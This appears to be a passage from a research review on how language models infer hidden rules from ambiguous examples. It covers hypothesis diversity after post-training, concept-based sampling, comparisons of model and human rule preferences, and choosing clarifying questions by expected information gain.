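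On the hardest Boolean tasks in HypoSpace, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect. Recovery stayed between 46% and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 9% and 14% for GPT-4o. Allowing three times as many proposals barely changed the results for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but Gemini's recovery fell by about 10 percentage points. In some cases, the extra proposals were mostly duplicates or no longer fit the observations.

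Taking more samples does help on other tasks. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) had models with 3 to 32 billion parameters infer hidden Python functions from examples. The system normally sampled 64 programs at a time. When the researchers varied this number from 2 to 256, accuracy rose with it and was still rising at the top of the range. In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, the system ended with no program that fit all the answers it had received. The researchers found that success depended mainly on whether the model proposed a correct program at all.

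These findings are compatible. If each independent draw has even a small chance of producing a correct program, more draws make finding one more likely. The HypoSpace test, however, required a whole set of hypotheses, including complex formulas that the models almost never write.

### Whether post-training narrows the range

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give good answers. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided reasoning models in *Induction and Inquiry* partly because they expected post-training to narrow the range of hypotheses a model proposes.

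Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the narrowing through versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including maths, coding, summaries and stories. The researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

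| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Learning from better and worse answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction-following model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety while imitating answers from just two other models. The instruction-following model learned from more varied sources and lost less variety at that stage, but it ended up with about as little. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, lost little variety. However, they were less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning model.

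Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one coding test, 57% to 64% remained on maths problems, and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Having the reasoning model answer without writing out its reasoning made it less accurate on many tasks and did not restore the variety.

These results only partly support avoiding reasoning models. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 produced much less varied output than its base model, but so did the ordinary instruction-following version. In HypoSpace, reasoning models generally recovered more hypotheses than the others on the medium and hard tasks, but most of them were also newer and stronger. Neither study tested how training changes the set of rules that a single model proposes for the same examples.

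Larger models don't always give more varied answers either. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied among instruction-tuned models. In a separate experiment, training on more example answers reduced variety further. The researchers suggest that models learn the narrow range of subjects in the example answers as well as how to respond, and that larger models copy this range more closely.

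Their remedy separates the two. During the first stage of training, each document comes with short notes on its topic and other features, so the model learns to write a wide range of notes. Post-training then teaches the model to write good answers that follow given notes, without changing how it chooses the notes. A model with 2.5 billion parameters trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base model. The method has to be part of a model's training from the start, so it can't help someone using an existing model.

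### Proposing concepts before rules

Lee and colleagues developed a method called Mixture of Concepts that works with existing models. It has three steps:

1. The model reads the examples and lists several simple concepts that might help, such as "arithmetic operations" and "counting".
2. The system puts each concept into a separate prompt as a hint, and the model writes an English rule and a Python function for it.
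3. The system runs the functions on the examples and submits one that reproduces them all.

The method relies on a model rarely repeating itself within a single list. In one problem, the correct rule was to output the length of the input list. The hint "arithmetic operations" led to an incorrect function that halved the sum of the numbers, while a hint about counting led to the correct function.

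Suppose that only 1% of a model's independent draws involve counting, and that half of those give the correct rule. The chance of getting the correct rule is then 0.5% on each draw and about 4% in eight draws. If the model instead works from a list of eight concepts that includes counting, the chance rises to 50%. If counting isn't on the list, listing concepts may do no better than ordinary sampling.

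The researchers tested the method on list functions, MiniARC, basic Python tasks and text editing. The table gives averages over these four sets, with eight proposed rules per task:

| Model | Tasks solved, ordinary sampling | Tasks solved, with concepts | Distinct rules, ordinary sampling | Distinct rules, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.2% | 43.7% | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 50.9% | 4.12 | 4.71 |
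| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.6% | 44.6% | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.7% | 47.8% | 3.81 | 4.53 |

Accuracy rose by 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points, but Llama's score on MiniARC fell from 9.2% to 7.7%. When the models proposed only one rule, the concepts made no consistent difference, which suggests that the benefit came from variety rather than better reasoning.

Two rules per concept worked better than one. With 32 proposals, GPT-4o-mini solved 45.4% of tasks using ordinary sampling, 47.8% using one rule for each of 32 concepts, and 52.0% using two rules for each of 16 concepts. A second attempt can correct a coding mistake or find another rule based on the same concept.

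The researchers also describe two tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed to solve in more than 500 independent samples but solved with 64 concept-based samples. In one, the correct output was "false" for prime numbers and "true" for other numbers, and the helpful hint was "prime numbers". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. The concept-based method requires one extra request, for the list of concepts, and slightly longer prompts afterwards.

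### Asking for each level of complexity

To counter the preference for simple hypotheses, Chen and colleagues asked models for formulas with exactly zero operators, then exactly one, and so on. The prompts still told the models to avoid earlier proposals. The table shows recovery on a set of Boolean tasks:

| Model | Usual prompt | By complexity level | Complex formulas, by level |
|---|---|---|---|
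| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 30.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 33.3% | 37.2% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17.9% | 25.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 14.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |

With the usual prompt, no model recovered any complex formulas. Asking by level raised overall recovery for four of the seven models, and four recovered at least some complex formulas. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two best models under the usual prompt, lost more simple formulas than they gained complex ones.

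The test also used information that a real system wouldn't have. The researchers counted the fitting formulas at each level from the full list of answers and divided the proposals among the levels accordingly. Someone without that list could give every level the same number of proposals, but might waste many on levels with few fitting formulas.

### Showing the model its earlier proposals

A system can also include the earlier proposals in the prompt and ask for something different. The HypoSpace prompts already do this, so the results above show the limits of the method. Springer and colleagues tested a similar approach with stories and found that asking an instruction-tuned model for several different stories in one answer produced more variety than separate requests, but less than the base model produced.

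The total number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, grows quickly as the list of rules gets longer. If each rule takes 20 tokens, repeating all the earlier rules in each of 160 prompts adds about 250,000 tokens. Software can instead remove duplicates after the model has written them, which keeps the prompts short but doesn't make new rules more likely.

The list also complicates importance sampling, because the model's probability of writing each rule now changes with every prompt. Ellis's shortcut doesn't use those probabilities, so it avoids the problem.

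### Using several models, and the risk of forced variety

Different models tend to give different answers, so combining them can widen the pool of candidates. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 consistently proved a mathematical statement by induction, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 tended to use Euler's theorem. Repeated sampling from one model gave diminishing returns, but even together the models missed many valid answers.

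*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that samples hypotheses from a small model in batches and groups them by the kind of mechanism they propose. It stops sampling when the proportions of the groups stabilise, and a larger model then uses the results to write a main hypothesis and alternatives. Small models can produce large samples with little compute, but some hypotheses may still be missing when the proportions are stable. In the earlier example with 100 rules, the five most common rules would settle at a combined share of about 95% of the proposals long before most of the other rules had appeared.

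Asking for variety can also make the proposals worse. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) tested this on the task of matching facts from tables to concepts in a taxonomy. For each fact, the model wrote four hypotheses, and the system used each one to retrieve 200 concepts. The table shows how often the correct concept was among those retrieved:

| How the model wrote the hypotheses | Any of the four | One hypothesis, on average |
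|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeated sampling | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Asked for varied hypotheses | 66.4% | 55.5% |
| Asked to vary particular aspects | 68.2% | 60.4% |

The varied hypotheses overlapped less, but each was less likely to lead to the correct concept, and together they led to fewer correct concepts. This was a small trial used to design a retrieval system, so the figures may not apply to inferring rules. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) addresses the same risk by measuring "useful diversity", which considers only responses that lead to a correct answer. For ambiguous tasks, the equivalent is counting only the different rules that fit the examples, as HypoSpace's recovery measure does.

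## Which rules models favour, compared with people

A model and a person may find different rules obvious, even when several fitting rules are easy to state. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules that models and people gave for the same puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks that people find fairly easy. Each task illustrates one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and the designers supplied the rule they had in mind.

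The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each of 480 test grids, the model gave an output grid and an English rule. The grid matched the rule in over 90% of cases, so the rules are reasonable evidence of how the models solved the tasks. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- **Correct-intended** rules work on the examples and use the idea the designers had in mind.
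- **Correct-unintended** rules also work on the examples but use some other idea.
- **Incorrect** rules fail on the examples.

### A rule based on colour codes

In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. The models read each grid as rows of digits, where each digit represents a colour. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour digit, and remove the first two.

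The following invented grids show how both rules can fit an example. Each grid contains four shapes of the same size, so Gemini's rule depends only on the colour codes:

| Position | Example grid | New grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | blue (1) | grey (5) |
| Second | green (3) | green (3) |
| Third | yellow (4) | yellow (4) |
| Bottom | red (2) | red (2) |

In the example grid, both rules remove blue and red. In the new grid, the intended rule removes grey and red, while Gemini's removes red and green. Someone looking at coloured squares has no reason to think that blue comes before red, so Gemini's rule is unlikely to occur to them. In the real task, Gemini's rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong output for the test grid.

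An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another task, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest values, sort them, and return the second smallest if there were several. It happened to give the correct output, so checking only the grid would not have revealed the difference.

### How often the rules differed

The table covers the models' answers with text input and access to Python. The last four columns divide up the correct output grids by the kind of rule behind them:

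| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini were based on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Most of the difference came from unintended rules, as incorrect rules were only somewhat more common among the models than among people.

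The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of people's rules for correct answers. Leaving those out raises the human share from 7% to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the one in the table. The study also has no human rules for wrong answers.

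A second problem is that people saw coloured images while the models read digits. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would find the same shortcuts.

Many of the models' unintended rules did not involve colour codes. For a task about which shape lies at the bottom of an overlapping stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This works when the lowest shape is also the most hidden, but not in general. Gemini decided whether a cell was outside a shape by looking for a path of black cells to the edge of the grid. In other tasks, o3 in effect wrote a separate rule for each example. Compared with the models' rules, people's rules used words like "object", "shape" and "line" more often and words like "cell", "row" and "value" less often.

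### Images, repeated runs and symbols

With images instead of digits, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the correct grid for 29.2%. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%, and Claude stated it for 14.4% and solved 6.9%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object. Accuracy therefore underestimates how often these models find the intended rule when the tasks are given as images, and overestimates it when they are given as text.

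Switching from text to images does not eliminate unintended rules, though. In a single run, o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the tasks with text, compared with 40% with images. Of its correct answers to images, 19% used an unintended rule.

Running a model several times helped more. Across all its text runs, which used different settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the tasks. The three models together covered 95%, and the whole group of people covered 99%. So for many tasks, o3 could state the intended rule but did not do so on every run. A system that collects many proposals would often have the right rule among them, but would then need a good way to choose it.

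Beger and colleagues also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", which left the puzzles themselves unchanged. The average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that training on ARC puzzles had overfitted the model to the usual format. The unusual symbols could also have made the grids harder to read, so the drop does not prove that GPT-5.2 used numerical shortcuts.

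### Using one rule in several ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each ARC task in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five other ways:

- write a program for it
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

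GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude solved 84% to 89% of the tasks in the usual way. The five models got all five uses right on only 21% to 58% of tasks. Some drop is inevitable, since a model with a 90% chance of success on each use and independent errors would get all five right only 59% of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule that they had correctly written as a program, so a model that states a rule correctly may not judge new cases by it.

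The intended rule can be unclear even for a puzzle with an official answer. In one ARC task discussed in the study, each row of a 3 by 3 grid contains one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. Two existing programs generate extra examples for this task, and both fit the original examples. One keeps the 3 by 3 size, while the other allows wider grids and divides each row into thirds. The researchers preferred programs that stay close to the original examples, since a solver would have little reason to guess the extension to wider grids.

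### Ten tests for each rule

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids, for the 16 ConceptARC concepts. They checked by hand that the three examples were enough to infer each rule.

Of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%, so in about 70% of the tasks it got some grids right and others wrong. An unintended rule that sometimes gives the same answer as the intended one would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in applying the right rule. The researchers did not classify the models' rules, so the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

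They found some evidence that a different model, a small vision model trained only on the new tasks, struggled partly because it had too few examples. It fully solved 2% of the tasks with three examples per task and 58.3% with 24, which was more than any of the reasoning models solved with three. Extra examples rule out more of the alternatives, but they also give a small network more to learn from.

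The researchers then looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represents tasks internally. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at the end of the third example. For each task, they compared one task that shared a label with it and one that didn't, and counted how often the first was closer. A score of 50% would mean that the label made no difference. The table shows the layer where grouping by action was strongest:

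| Label | How often the task with the same label was closer |
|---|---|
| Action, such as recolouring, removing or moving | 73.4% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| How the rule selects objects | 57.7% |

The activations grouped tasks more by action (what happens to the objects) than by concept or by which objects are affected. Visual similarity between the grids explained little of this, since comparing only similar-looking tasks lowered the score for actions just slightly, from 73.4% to 71.6%.

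Gemini's colour-code rule shows the same split, but it is a single example from another model. The rule had the right action, removing two shapes, but the wrong way of selecting them. Mondorf and colleagues also point out that their results are correlational, so they don't show that the model uses these groupings when it solves a task.

### What models do with one number, and with four

A preference for numerical rules is less strange in the number game, where the numbers have an order. Bazigaran and Sohn compared people's answers with those of OpenAI's o1-mini, which judged all the numbers from 1 to 100 for each set of examples. They then fitted a version of Tenenbaum's model to both, adjusting how the prior was split between arithmetical rules and intervals. The best fit gave arithmetical rules 90% of the prior for people and 100% for o1-mini. People sometimes treated nearby numbers as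 similar, while o1-mini showed little sign of this.

People and o1-mini differed most when given only one example. After seeing only the number 10, people found numbers near 10 and numbers that shared a rule with it somewhat plausible, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 10 itself.

Given the single example 16, a learner that ignores the prior and picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood would choose "only 16", which has a likelihood of 1, compared with 1/6 for "powers of two". Hardly anyone would mean "only 16". Of the versions the researchers tried, this maximum-likelihood model matched o1-mini best and people worst. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the full Bayesian model as people's were.

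Other models made the opposite mistake. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and four older or smaller models on the same game. When asked a simple yes-or-no question, the models mostly answered yes. Llama 3 8B accepted 85% of the numbers, while people accepted 24%.

The "suspicious coincidences" in the title are those that underlie the size principle. For example, 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd, but they also all end in 3, so people infer the narrower rule. The models showed little or none of this effect, and GPT-4o improved only slightly as the number of examples grew.

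GPT-4o almost always answered correctly when asked whether a number was even, square or a power of two, so it didn't lack the relevant knowledge. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o favoured narrow rules about as much as people did. The other models improved less consistently. The researchers found similar effects with cities, where Austin, Dallas and Houston suggest "cities in Texas" more than "cities in the US", but had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

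These older models answered directly, without first writing and weighing a list of rules. Ellis's system applies the size principle separately, so it doesn't need a proposer that is sensitive to coincidences. The result for GPT-4o also suggests that a model makes better judgments when it is given the possible rules. But the researchers supplied the properties, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o would have proposed the right ones.

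### "Any one of these" or "these together"

Models and adults share some preferences. In the Blicket test, a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The rule can be disjunctive, meaning that any one blicket is enough, or conjunctive, meaning that the blickets are needed together. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models reliably inferred disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones.

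Adults in earlier experiments had the same difficulty, but *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) describes research in which young children learned both kinds of rule equally well when they had enough evidence.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults and models choose their own tests of a similar machine with four objects. The table shows how often they identified both the right objects and the right kind of rule. There were 51 adults and 24 runs of each model for each kind of rule:

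| Learner | Any one is enough | Needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both kinds of rule, so the weakness is not universal even among models from 2025.

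Part of the gap would remain for a learner with no bias at all, because conjunctive rules take more evidence to identify. Suppose a learner knows that exactly two of the four objects matter. There are six possible pairs and two kinds of rule, which makes 12 hypotheses. The learner tests object A alone:

- If the machine lights up, one object must be enough and A must be in the pair. Three hypotheses are left.
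- If it stays dark, nine are left: the three disjunctive rules without A, and all six conjunctive rules.

When the rule is conjunctive, a single object never lights the machine, so testing one object always gives the less informative result. Even testing the right pair together leaves six hypotheses, five of them disjunctive. Adults in the study used an average of 9.6 tests for conjunctive rules and 6.4 for disjunctive ones.

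Adults' difficulty with conjunctive rules also depends partly on how they get their evidence. When the rule was conjunctive, 82% of adults who ran their own tests picked the right kind of rule from the two options, compared with 69% of those who watched the same tests without choosing them and 57% of those who planned tests but then saw the results of someone else's. A poor choice of tests can also preserve a wrong first guess, and *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this confirmation bias in models with a version of the Blicket test.

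The same ambiguity could easily come up in everyday requests. Someone might mark several emails for a quick reply, all of them urgent and from clients. These examples fit "urgent", "from a client", "urgent or from a client" and "urgent and from a client". A model that favours "or" would mark too many emails if the person meant "and".

A model can share one human bias about causes without sharing the others. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) gave more than 20 models questions about two independent causes of the same effect. When the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely, but people tend to lower their estimate of the other cause too little. Most of the models did not show this bias. They also reasoned more strictly from the stated causes, while people seemed to allow for unmentioned ones.

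### Which feature stands out

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how models choose between features. In its benchmark, AmbiBench, each sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The learner saw one example of each label, consistent with either feature, and an instruction that did not specify the relevant feature.

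People were right about half the time on most of the tasks, as expected from guessing. But they were right every time on the task where the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, such as "may not be in the film studio". The other possible rule was whether the sentence contained a proper name. People apparently found the negation much more noticeable, while the models showed no such preference.

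People's preference for negation over proper names helped them only because negation was the intended feature. If it had been proper names, the same preference would have led people to the wrong answer whenever the two features implied different labels.

Training also changed how well models resolved the ambiguity. With up to 20 labelled examples, the best model, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, did better than people. A version of GPT-3 without that training did worse, but caught up after further training on 272 ambiguous examples from other AmbiBench tasks. Training on similar examples in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. The models are now very old, but the comparison still shows that the improvement came from practice with ambiguity.

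### When a bias helps and when it hurts

People who explain a task usually rely on the listener having similar biases. Someone who gives 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples expects the listener to think of powers of two, so they don't rule out "any number below 70". A model with the same preference is more likely to understand what the person meant.

People's mistakes are also similar to one another. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people. Average accuracy was about 90% in one experiment and 80% in the other, and when people were wrong, they often submitted the same wrong grid. Someone experienced at explaining a task may know the common misreadings and add an example to prevent them, but would probably not think to prevent a misreading based on colour codes.

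A bias toward rules that people favour, like the bias toward simple hypotheses, becomes a problem when the person has an unusual rule in mind, such as "powers of two except 32". The system then needs another example or an answer to a question.

How much harm a non-human bias does depends on how the system uses the proposals. Suppose that two rules fit the examples. People mean the first rule 95% of the time, but the model proposes it only 30% of the time and otherwise proposes the second. If the system takes a single proposal, it gets the person's rule

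0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 32%

of the time. If it draws ten independent proposals, the first rule is among them 97% of the time. A prior tuned to people's judgments, like Ellis's, could then rank the first rule above the second, and the system would be right about 92% of the time. Weighting the rules by how often the model proposed them would mostly favour the second rule and keep the bias.

The source of the prior matters, as does the number of proposals. Chan and Cotterell used a language model's own probabilities as the prior over programs, and found that the prior's poor calibration limited how accurately their system identified the target program.

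A bias does no practical harm if the model's rule and the person's rule agree on every case the person cares about. Claude's rule for finding the middle colour would be good enough if the middle colour were always the second smallest of the rarest values. The difference matters when the system gets new kinds of input, or when a person reads the rule to check it.

Designers can test for some biases that come from the encoding. If the colour codes are arbitrary, a system can shuffle them, update any colours named in each proposed rule, and run the rule on the recoded examples. "Remove the top and bottom objects" will still fit, but a rule that sorts shapes by colour code will usually fail. Shuffling would not expose Claude's rule about overlapping shapes, because that rule doesn't depend on the codes. To rule it out, designers need a new example in which the lowest shape is not the most hidden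 one.

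## Choosing questions and tests that separate the candidates

A new example helps a system choose between rules only if the rules classify it differently. The number 4 fits both "even numbers" and "powers of two", and 7 fits neither, so asking about either number wouldn't show which rule the person meant. Asking about 24 would, because it is even but not a power of two. When dozens of rules fit the examples so far, one question rarely identifies the right rule, so the system needs a way to compare questions.

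### Expected information gain

The usual measure is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. It uses entropy as the measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ over h of p(h) × log₂ p(h)

where p(h) is the current probability of rule h. Eight equally likely rules have an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of eight. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the answer:

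EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ over answers a of P(a) × H(after a)

For eight equally likely rules and a yes-or-no question, the gain depends on how the question divides them:

| Rules that predict each answer | Average entropy left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 3 and 5 | 2.05 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 2 and 6 | 2.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1 and 7 | 2.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 0 and 8 | 3.00 bits | 0 bits |

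If a question separates one of eight rules from the other seven, one answer identifies the right rule and provides all 3 bits of information, but this happens only one time in eight. The other answer eliminates a single rule and provides 0.19 bits. A system that can always halve the pool needs three questions to find the right rule, while asking about one rule at a time takes 4.4 questions on average.

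When the rules aren't equally likely, the best question also depends on their weights. The next table uses "even numbers", "powers of two" and "powers of two except 32", with the priors of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 from the earlier example:

| How the system treats the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 | Gain from asking about 24 | Gain from asking about 32 |
|---|---|---|
| As random draws from the concept | 0.003 bits | 0.25 bits |
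| As numbers picked without regard to the rule | 1.00 bit | 0.08 bits |

If the examples are random draws, they make "even numbers" very unlikely, so the system should ask about 32. If they aren't, "even numbers" is still as likely as before, and the system should ask about 24. So a wrong assumption about how the person chose the examples can lead to a poor question as well as a poor guess.

Some questions have uncertain answers even when the rule is known. An equivalent formula makes this easier to handle:

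EIG(q) = H(answer) − average over rules of H(answer, given the rule)

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a game of guessing a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" is hard to predict beforehand (0.97 bits of uncertainty) but mostly clear once the person is known (0.17 bits), so the question gains 0.80 bits of information. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is also hard to predict (0.89 bits), but knowing who the person is hardly helps (0.88 bits), so that question gains only 0.01 bits.

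Choosing the best question at each step doesn't always give the best sequence. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a test that reveals little may have to come before a more informative one. In a game, for instance, a player may have to fetch a key, which reveals nothing about the rules, before testing what is behind a locked door.

### Active Task Disambiguation

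Applying the formula requires a set of candidates and a predicted answer for each one. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply both.

They start with a formal definition of an ambiguous task. A problem statement consists of requirements R, which every acceptable solution must meet, and context C, which may make some solutions more attractive than others. Let H be the set of all solutions that meet R, and H* the set that the person would accept. The task is ambiguous if H contains all of H* and at least one other solution:

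H ⊋ H*

In the number game, R is the requirement that the rule accept 16, 8, 2 and 64. If H* contains only "powers of two except 32", the task is ambiguous, because "powers of two" also meets R.

This definition doesn't depend on the model. Varied answers don't prove that a task is ambiguous, because a model may give many different answers to a clear task that is too hard for it. A model may also give the same answer every time to an ambiguous task.

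The method repeats six steps:

1. The model generates N candidate solutions that meet the requirements.
2. It writes M candidate questions.
3. For each question, the system works out the answer that each candidate solution implies.
4. It scores each question by how evenly these answers divide the solutions.
5. It puts the question with the highest score to the person.
6. It adds the answer to the requirements.

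The score treats all the sampled solutions as equally likely. If n_a of the N solutions imply answer a, then

score = −Σ over answers a of (n_a / N) × log₂(n_a / N)

This equals the expected information gain when each solution implies exactly one answer. A question with n possible answers can yield at most log₂ n bits, so questions with more answers can be more informative. At the extreme, the system could list every candidate and ask which one the person meant, but the person would have to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore let the system subtract a penalty for each question, although they treated the penalty as constant in their experiments.

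### Results against asking the model for a good question

The first experiment was a game of Twenty Questions about animals, cut to ten questions. There were 15 hidden animals, including a pangolin and a toucan, and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions. At each turn, the system sampled 20 animals and compared five questions. Afterwards the guessing model listed ten animals from most to least likely. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was missing. The table shows average scores after ten questions:

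| How the system chose the question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote one question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Model wrote five and picked the best | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Information gain, with animals equally likely | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Information gain, with the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Scoring the questions by information gain worked best for all three models, but only when the system ignored the models' own probabilities for the animals, which favoured certain animals too strongly. GPT-4o-mini did almost as well by picking from its own five questions, so the benefit of explicit scoring may be smaller for stronger models.

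As the answers accumulated, GPT-3.5 proposed more animals that contradicted them, and filtering those animals out improved the results. Asking for a diverse list improved coverage, especially in small samples. The chosen questions also narrowed a list of 500 animals faster than those from the other methods, so 20 samples represented the larger set reasonably well.

The second experiment used programming tasks with short written instructions. One instruction asks for a function that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could return only [3], or it could keep one copy of each number and return [4, 3, 5]. Each question is a test input, and the person supplies the correct output. In a simpler version, the model proposes both the input and the output, and the person confirms or rejects them. In the experiment, reference programs gave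 the answers instead of people.

The table shows the share of generated programs that passed hidden tests after four questions. HumanEval contains simple tasks, and APPS contains competition problems:

| Model and benchmark | Confirm or reject, model's choice | Confirm or reject, by gain | Give the output, model's choice | Give the output, by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
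| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-3.5, APPS | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Choosing questions by information gain helped in every row, though barely for GPT-4o-mini on the easier benchmark. Only part of the improvement came from resolving ambiguity, because each answer also became a test that later programs had to pass, which removes faulty programs even when the instruction is clear.

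The method needs more computation. With 20 solutions and 5 questions, one turn of the animal game takes roughly 125 calls to the model instead of one. The method also doesn't settle how to tell that a task is ambiguous or when to stop asking questions. The scoring assumes the answers are correct, but a real person might be mistaken or not know.

Choudhury and colleagues found larger gains with a similar method. On Twenty Questions, it raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting and never lowered it. It also improved film recommendations, even when a different model played the user. Like Kobalczyk and colleagues, they had to filter out candidates that contradicted earlier answers and give the rest equal weight, because models tended to put too much probability on a few options.

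Direct prompting may do worse partly because finding a good question is a separate skill from solving the problem. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems with one missing fact and a list of questions to choose from. The best models of 2024 and early 2025 picked a right question over 80% of the time for school maths, but only 40–50% of the time for logic and planning. They often failed to pick one even on problems they could solve when given all the facts.

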